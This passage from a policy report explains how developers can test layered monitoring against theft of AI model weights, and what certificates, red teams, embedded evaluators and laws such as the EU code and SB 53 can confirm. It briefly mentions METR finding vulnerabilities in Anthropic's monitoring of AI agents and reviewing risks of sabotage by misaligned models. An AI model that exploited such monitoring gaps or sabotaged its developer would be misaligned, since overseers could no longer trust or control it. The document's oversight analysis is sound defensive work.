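A developer could run 299 tests of an automatic detector, but if each alarm needs a human investigation, the tests would wear out the staff long before they were finished. Demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raised the same problem for software on which lives depend. They argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. A developer who multiplies three modest miss rates to get a tiny one avoids the testing only by assuming that the layers are independent, which is what the developer needs to prove.

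Planted thefts can at least reveal strong dependence. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance, which is F₁ × F₂ / T for two programs that fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests. If two detectors each miss 30 of 300 planted thefts, about three thefts should get past both by chance. If twelve do, the excess is almost six standard deviations, and the developer should look for a shared cause. The thefts that both detectors missed are usually the quickest clue to that cause.

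### Red teams and switching layers off

A red team, a group of specialists who play the attacker, can find routes and dependencies that nobody thought to list. It can also choose the weakest point, as a real thief would, whereas planted thefts follow a script. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that the EU's Code of Practice for AI models calls for simulated attack exercises, independent testing of model security, and protection against insiders.

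To test the claim that a single compromise is not enough, the developer should give the red team one compromise at the start, such as an administrator's account on the main login system, and ask the team to remove a decoy unnoticed. If the team succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails, the claim gains only some support, because a team with two weeks can't represent a state with years to prepare.

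The most direct evidence comes from disabling each layer in turn and repeating the planted thefts. Five layers and four routes make 20 combinations, and at least one of the remaining detectors should raise an alarm in each. Testers should also disable each component the layers share, such as the login system, the main alarm channel and the service that sets the clocks, because a scheme that survives the loss of any one layer can still fail when a shared component does.

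Switching a layer off is also an easier test than a real attack, because a dark camera or a silent log attracts attention, while a compromised one may keep sending normal-looking data. In Ding's case, the badge reader kept working but recorded a false entry. Testers should therefore also make each layer send normal-looking data during a staged theft, and check whether staff notice that it contradicts the other layers.

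These tests briefly weaken real protection, and an insider who knows the timetable could exploit the gap. The developer can run most of them on a separate copy of the system that holds only decoys, but has to run some on the real system because the copy may lack the dependency that matters. Few people should know the dates of those tests, and a temporary guard, such as a block on all large transfers, should cover the route.

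*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who can reach each part of a model's infrastructure and how they use that access. Such a team would be well placed to run these tests, but the tests should also cover its own work. If the team reads every alarm through accounts that the main login system controls, the developer should add the team to the dependency map as a single point of failure.

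A safety case has to hold for as long as the system is in use, but each test result is valid only for a limited time. A merger between two suppliers, a new data centre or a change of administrator can join layers that were separate when tested. So can a single setting, as happened with Anthropic's safety filter and its log. A developer can catch some of these changes by automatically rerunning the single-compromise test whenever the dependency map changes, and can refuse any change that leaves a route without a detector. Changes that nobody enters in the map will show up only in the next round of planted thefts, so the time between rounds limits how long such a gap can stay hidden.

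## What outside reviewers and regulators can confirm

A developer can run all these tests and keep the results private. Outsiders then learn about its security from press leaks, certificates, reviewers with inside access and legally required disclosures.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's version of its story.

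Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, thinks neither fully meets SL3. According to Free Press Journal, she said better protection would require isolated systems, stronger supply-chain controls and tighter limits on what employees can see. She wants the US government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

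Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. According to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, OpenAI called protecting its models a leading concern and said it relied on several kinds of safeguard, some of which use AI. That reply does not show whether one compromise could defeat several of the safeguards.

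An Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to Ynet's Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that no incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in such a competitive industry. The number of repairs is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know how serious the flaws were or how many remain.

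The assessments are not public, and "at or just below SL3" doesn't show whether a developer has independent layers of monitoring. RAND's 2024 levels require two independent layers at SL3 and none at SL2. A developer with two independent layers could be rated just below SL3 because it lacks a few of RAND's 262 controls. Another could get the same rating even though its storage log, traffic meter and door records all depend on one login system.

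### What each kind of check can show

| Check | What it can confirm | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The required controls were in place at the time of the audit | Controls that share an administrator or login; later changes |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers could break in during the test | Insiders, and any system outside the agreed scope |
| Red team with insider access | Which detectors still work after a given compromise | Operations that take years or need a recruited employee |
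| Review of internal evidence | Whether the developer's records support its claims | Records the developer doesn't supply |
| Embedded evaluator | Whether staff follow the rules from day to day | Systems the evaluator can't see |

A certificate is trustworthy only if the test behind it reliably finds security flaws. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other industries enforce security rules, describes a failure in the payment card industry. Companies that handle card data must pass automated scans of their networks, but some scanners did not consistently detect known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious weaknesses.

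When a penetration test finds no way in, readers need to know how long the testers had, which systems they could attack and whether they started with any access.

Testers with inside access can examine systems that an attacker on the internet might never reach. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities (METR, 2026).

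A reviewer can also examine evidence that the public never sees. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key Anthropic employees.

In October 2026, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its August risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was reviewing the part of the report that argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summed up the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

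METR's review concerned misbehaving models, not weight theft, so it does not rate Anthropic's weight security. It does show that a careful reader of a public report can get too favourable an impression of a company's monitoring. METR had also reviewed a section of an earlier Anthropic report, again not about weight theft, using additional non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

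A developer can mislead a reviewer who sees only the records it chooses to share. Suppose a security team closed 500 alarms last year and wrongly dismissed 25 of them. If the reviewer picks 50 at random, the chance of including at least one of the 25 is about 93%. A developer picking the 50 could leave out all 25. Reviewers should therefore choose their own samples, from a log that the developer can't edit.

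Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, with access like that of employees (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

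The outside evaluators described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* are supposed to report incidents, help assess the models' alignment and verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Those commitments could include weight security, but to check it the evaluators would need access to the storage log, the traffic meter and the records of past alarms.

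Attackers may target the evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though the key only gave access to public models. An evaluator should therefore be able to read the monitoring records but not open the weights or change a log.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the equipment that hosts them. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since 2 August 2026. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

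California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

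| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | The developer states which attackers it aims to stop, including insiders, and meets listed objectives | The developer describes its own approach; no minimum |
| Copies of weights | A register of every device and location that stores them | No specific rule |
| Outside checks of security | Independent security reviews and simulated attacks | No compulsory audit |
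| Reporting a theft of weights | Report to the EU's AI Office within days | Compulsory only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Independent layers | Not required | Not required |

The EU code is the more useful of the two for layered monitoring. A register of copies should help a developer find forgotten backups, and an independent reviewer might notice that one administrator controls both the weights and the log. But the code doesn't include this check. A developer could adopt every listed measure and run all of them from a single cloud account. The code also lets companies substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, which is sensible for unusual systems but makes companies harder to compare.

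SB 53 mainly requires developers to keep their own promises. A developer may be breaking the law if it promises two-party authorization and doesn't enforce it, but not if it never made the promise. This gives cautious developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

Congress could change the rules in California. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law, and thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. In an earlier set of proposals, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, those proposals included security requirements for weights, at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't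 shop around for a lenient one.

### What makes outside enforcement work

Older industries offer some evidence about which rules companies obey. Mitch and colleagues compared US security regimes in industries including nuclear, chemical, electricity, health and payment cards. They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

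The clearest finding from outside reviewers and regulators is that companies' own statements are not enough. US health officials at first relied mainly on healthcare organisations to assess themselves. When they began auditing a sample, they found widespread failures, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor authentication. It now requires independent assessments for many contracts.

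However, audits require enough qualified people to carry them out. The US health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the office enforcing it had 60 investigators, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. AI oversight should need fewer people because only a handful of companies train the leading models. A small team could visit each company several times a year if the government could recruit people with the right skills.

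An overseer also needs legal authority that lasts. The electricity industry's reliability body ran a voluntary scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it until Congress gave the body power to impose penalties in 2005. The law behind the security rules for chemical plants expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. Even before that, officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade.

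The nuclear regulator has the strongest tool because it can suspend or revoke the licence an operator needs to run a reactor. It also collects performance reports from operators and concentrates inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in the industries they studied used punishments sparingly and usually gave companies a chance to fix the problem first. An AI developer might be more willing to show an inspector a shared login system if the likely result were a deadline for separating it rather than a penalty.

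Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to apply these lessons to AI.

| Approach | What would make developers comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government standards for high-risk developers | Law, inspections, government penetration tests, fines and power to suspend operations | Heaviest burden on companies |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Loss of government business | Developers can opt out |
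| Certification by an industry body | Reputation | Standards may be lenient enough to attract members |
| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | Uneven protection |

Mitch and colleagues expect the first of the four approaches to give the most security, and they consider it the only one with strong potential against state attackers. That ranking seems right for weights, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. But it is a judgement based on case studies. The researchers could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because companies publish too little about their performance. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

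Regulators must also decide whether to prescribe methods or results. Detailed rules are easier to check, but companies may follow them and stop thinking about security. Flexible rules suit varied sites better, but the regulator then has to judge each company's plan.

A mix of specific rules and a required result would probably work best for independent layers. The regulator could require a few separations outright, such as barring anyone who administers the weights from administering their access log. For everything else, it could require that no single compromise leave a route to the weights without a working detector. The developer would submit its dependency map as evidence, and inspectors would choose which items to disable in a test.

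### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

A dependency map would also show a thief which account to attack first. An exact outbound limit would help a thief calculate how slowly to send data, and a list of unrepaired flaws would save months of searching. Developers therefore have good reasons to keep some details private, as Anthropic did when it redacted the caveats on six of its security controls.

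But a developer can hide an embarrassing weakness as easily as a dangerous one, and readers can't tell which it has hidden. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes, as Oliver Habryka did in the definition of an insider in Anthropic's published policy.

Governments also have to decide how much to disclose. In August 2026 the White House decided not to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models and to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework covers testing models, not protecting weights, but the objections to secrecy apply to both. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that Representative Lori Trahan argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

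Cryptographers have long held that a good system should stay secure even when an attacker knows its design, as long as the keys remain secret. This is a strong argument for publishing how a scheme separates its layers. For example, a hardware-enforced cap still slows a thief who knows about it. But the principle does little to justify publishing unfixed flaws.

A developer can therefore divide the information according to how much it would help a thief.

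| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Security level claimed, date and scope of the review, name of the reviewer | Everyone |
| Whether any single compromise leaves a route without a detector | Everyone, once the developer has fixed the gaps |
| Whether the fastest possible theft takes longer than the slowest response | Everyone |
| Exact outbound limit and response times | Cleared inspectors |
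| Dependency map and unrepaired flaws | Cleared inspectors, at the developer's premises |

Cleared inspectors are people whom a government has vetted to see secret information. The US already uses such inspectors for contractors that hold classified material, and a contractor that breaks the rules can lose its right to handle that material. Cleared inspectors could also compare a developer's defences with intelligence about real attackers, which the developer may never have seen. The public would still have to trust the inspectors, so the inspectors should at least publish a verdict and the number of problems they found.

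A sealed report would let a developer keep the details private now without being able to change them later. The developer gives the full report to a regulator and publishes only

c = HASH(r || report)

Here r is a long random string that the developer keeps with the report. The regulator releases r and the report after a theft or once the developer has repaired the flaws, and anyone can then recalculate c to check that the text is the original. If c were computed without r, an outsider could work out a short report, such as a single score from 1 to 5, by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matched. The seal stops a developer from falsely claiming after a theft that it had disclosed a weakness, but it can't show that the report was true.

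The EU code and SB 53 already contain part of this idea. Signatories of the code give the AI Office unredacted documents and may publish shorter versions. SB 53 lets developers redact details to protect their security or trade secrets, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

An outside reviewer can also read the hidden passages and tell the public whether they change the conclusion. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then published reviews of two versions of it. This method is limited because the reviewer's own evidence may be secret too. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that when METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the published version omitted some of the findings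 that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore could not follow all of METR's reasoning.

A second reviewer would help only if the two relied on different evidence. If both read the same documents, chosen by the developer, they would both miss whatever the developer left out. At least one of them should be able to search the developer's records directly, and someone other than the developer should choose and pay that reviewer.
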